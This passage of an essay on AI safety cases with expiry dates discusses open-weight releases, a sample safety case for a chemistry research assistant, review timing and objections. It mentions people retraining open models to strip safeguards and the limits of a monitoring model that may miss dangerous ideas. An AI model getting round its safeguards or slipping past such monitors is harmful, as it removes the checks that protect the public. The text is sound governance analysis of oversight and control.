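All of this assumes that the developer controls the system. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer generally cannot monitor how people use the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous version have an obvious reason not to install it. The correction works only where people choose to install it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

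A model whose weights have been released keeps working after its safety case expires. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any three months that a discovery makes a model seriously dangerous. A developer that hosts the model and reviews it every three months faces that 1% chance in each period and can then act on what it finds. If people use released weights for five years, the chance of such a discovery in that time is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the developer cannot act at any point. Releasing weights is therefore close to making a permanent claim, at least for as long as the model remains useful.

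Open weights have benefits, including for safety research, and many models are too weak for the difference between open and hosted weights to matter. Newer models will also overtake an older one, which reduces its marginal risk but not its absolute risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting a different margin of safety before release, based on likely attackers and society's ability to cope. Hosting a model for a year first would also help developers learn more about what it can do, though not what scientists will discover the year after. Theft creates the same problem as open release, even though nobody chose it, so a dated claim also has to assume that the weights stay secure.

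### An example for an AI research assistant

Suppose that a company hosts an AI assistant for university chemists. The core of its safety case might look like this.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Given science as of the knowledge date, the assistant is acceptably safe for planning and interpreting chemistry experiments at 40 named universities. The company logs all use, and the assistant cannot order materials or operate equipment. |
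| Knowledge date | 1 December 2026, for published work and the company's own unpublished results |
| Scientific assumption | No known method lets a small group make a chemical weapon capable of killing thousands without ingredients that suppliers monitor. |
| Operational assumption | The company can cut off every user within an hour. |
| Defeater | The assistant might itself suggest such a method, and a user might recognise it before the company does. |
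| Trigger | Anyone, including one of the company's own models, reports such a method. The company suspends all help with making chemicals within 24 hours, then reviews the case. |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027. Without a new case, the assistant shuts down. |

The example combines a dated claim with limits on access and on what the assistant can do. The company could test the operational assumption with a drill. It would support the scientific assumption by asking chemists to search the literature and try to refute it, ideally chemists with no stake in keeping the assistant online.

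The defeater is harder to answer. The company could have another model search the logs every day for methods that avoid monitored ingredients, but that model might miss the same idea. The company would have to record that possibility as a residual doubt and explain why it is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had listed defeaters to its own case without doing this, and argued that such a case cannot support a decision to deploy. They also criticised DeepMind for not defining "severe harm", so a full version of the example would have to put a number on "acceptably safe".

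The table covers only dangers related to chemical weapons, so no trigger would apply if the assistant helped a chemist discover something dangerous in another way, such as a new material that converts other materials into more of itself. The remaining protections would be the expiry date, the logs and the assistant's inability to make anything itself.

### Is three months short enough?

The example case expires 90 days after its knowledge date. If AI made both recognition and engineering ten times faster, a discovery like CRISPR would lead to a working gene drive in about 100 days. A discovery made the day after the knowledge date would then become a working capability about 11 days after the case expired. A new case that accounted for the discovery could be ready just in time.

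The company also needs time to review the new case. An outside review as slow as the one of DeepMind's case would finish on about the day the example expired. If the company instead started the 90 days when the reviewers finished, up to six months could pass between the knowledge date and expiry, far longer than 3.3 months. Seven months can pass between Anthropic's coverage date and its next report. That would also be too long for a gap of 3.3 months, but short enough for the historical gap of 33 months, or for the 10.5 months that would result if only recognition became ten times faster.

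For most renewals, reviewers could save time by checking only the register entries that new work affects. AI could help by comparing each day's new papers with the register. The 24-hour trigger is much faster than either, but only if the company has thought to watch for the discovery.

No review period is short enough for hazards that need only information, such as the attack on SIKE. The company has to rely on limits that are already in place when such a discovery happens.

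### False comfort or a ban on research?

One objection to dated claims is that they comfort people without protecting them. Readers may remember "acceptably safe" and forget the date. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defends the method but acknowledges that writing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. A company could renew a dated claim every three months by changing only the date.

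The opposite objection is that anything stronger would stop research altogether, as Barnett and Thiergart's rule would if it covered science that no one has conceived yet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that broadly suppressing AI's scientific abilities could hold back medicine, public health and research into defences. It recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science.

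A safety claim with an expiry date gives false comfort when nobody monitors its assumptions and the system keeps running after the case expires. It then protects people no better than a claim without a date, but sounds more careful. Leaving out the date, however, makes the claim no less dependent on present science, and makes that dependence harder to see. Reviewers can also check whether a renewal involved a real review by asking which assumptions the company examined, what it found, and when it last practised shutting the system down.

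The worry about blocking research is justified if safety cases must make the permanent claim, since nobody could meet that demand, but it is much weaker if the demand is for limits. The chemists in the example could still plan experiments and interpret results, though they would have to sign in and order their own materials, and they might lose the assistant's help for a few weeks after a false alarm.

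A safety case should therefore have to show more when the developer cannot undo the decision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly calls for assessment before deployment, and for developers to be ready to intervene and roll back afterwards, where a risk is urgent and the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A company that can withdraw its model within an hour can reasonably start with a claim tied to a date and correct it later. But it should have to show much more before publishing the weights of a model that is very good at chemistry, because it cannot correct anything afterwards.
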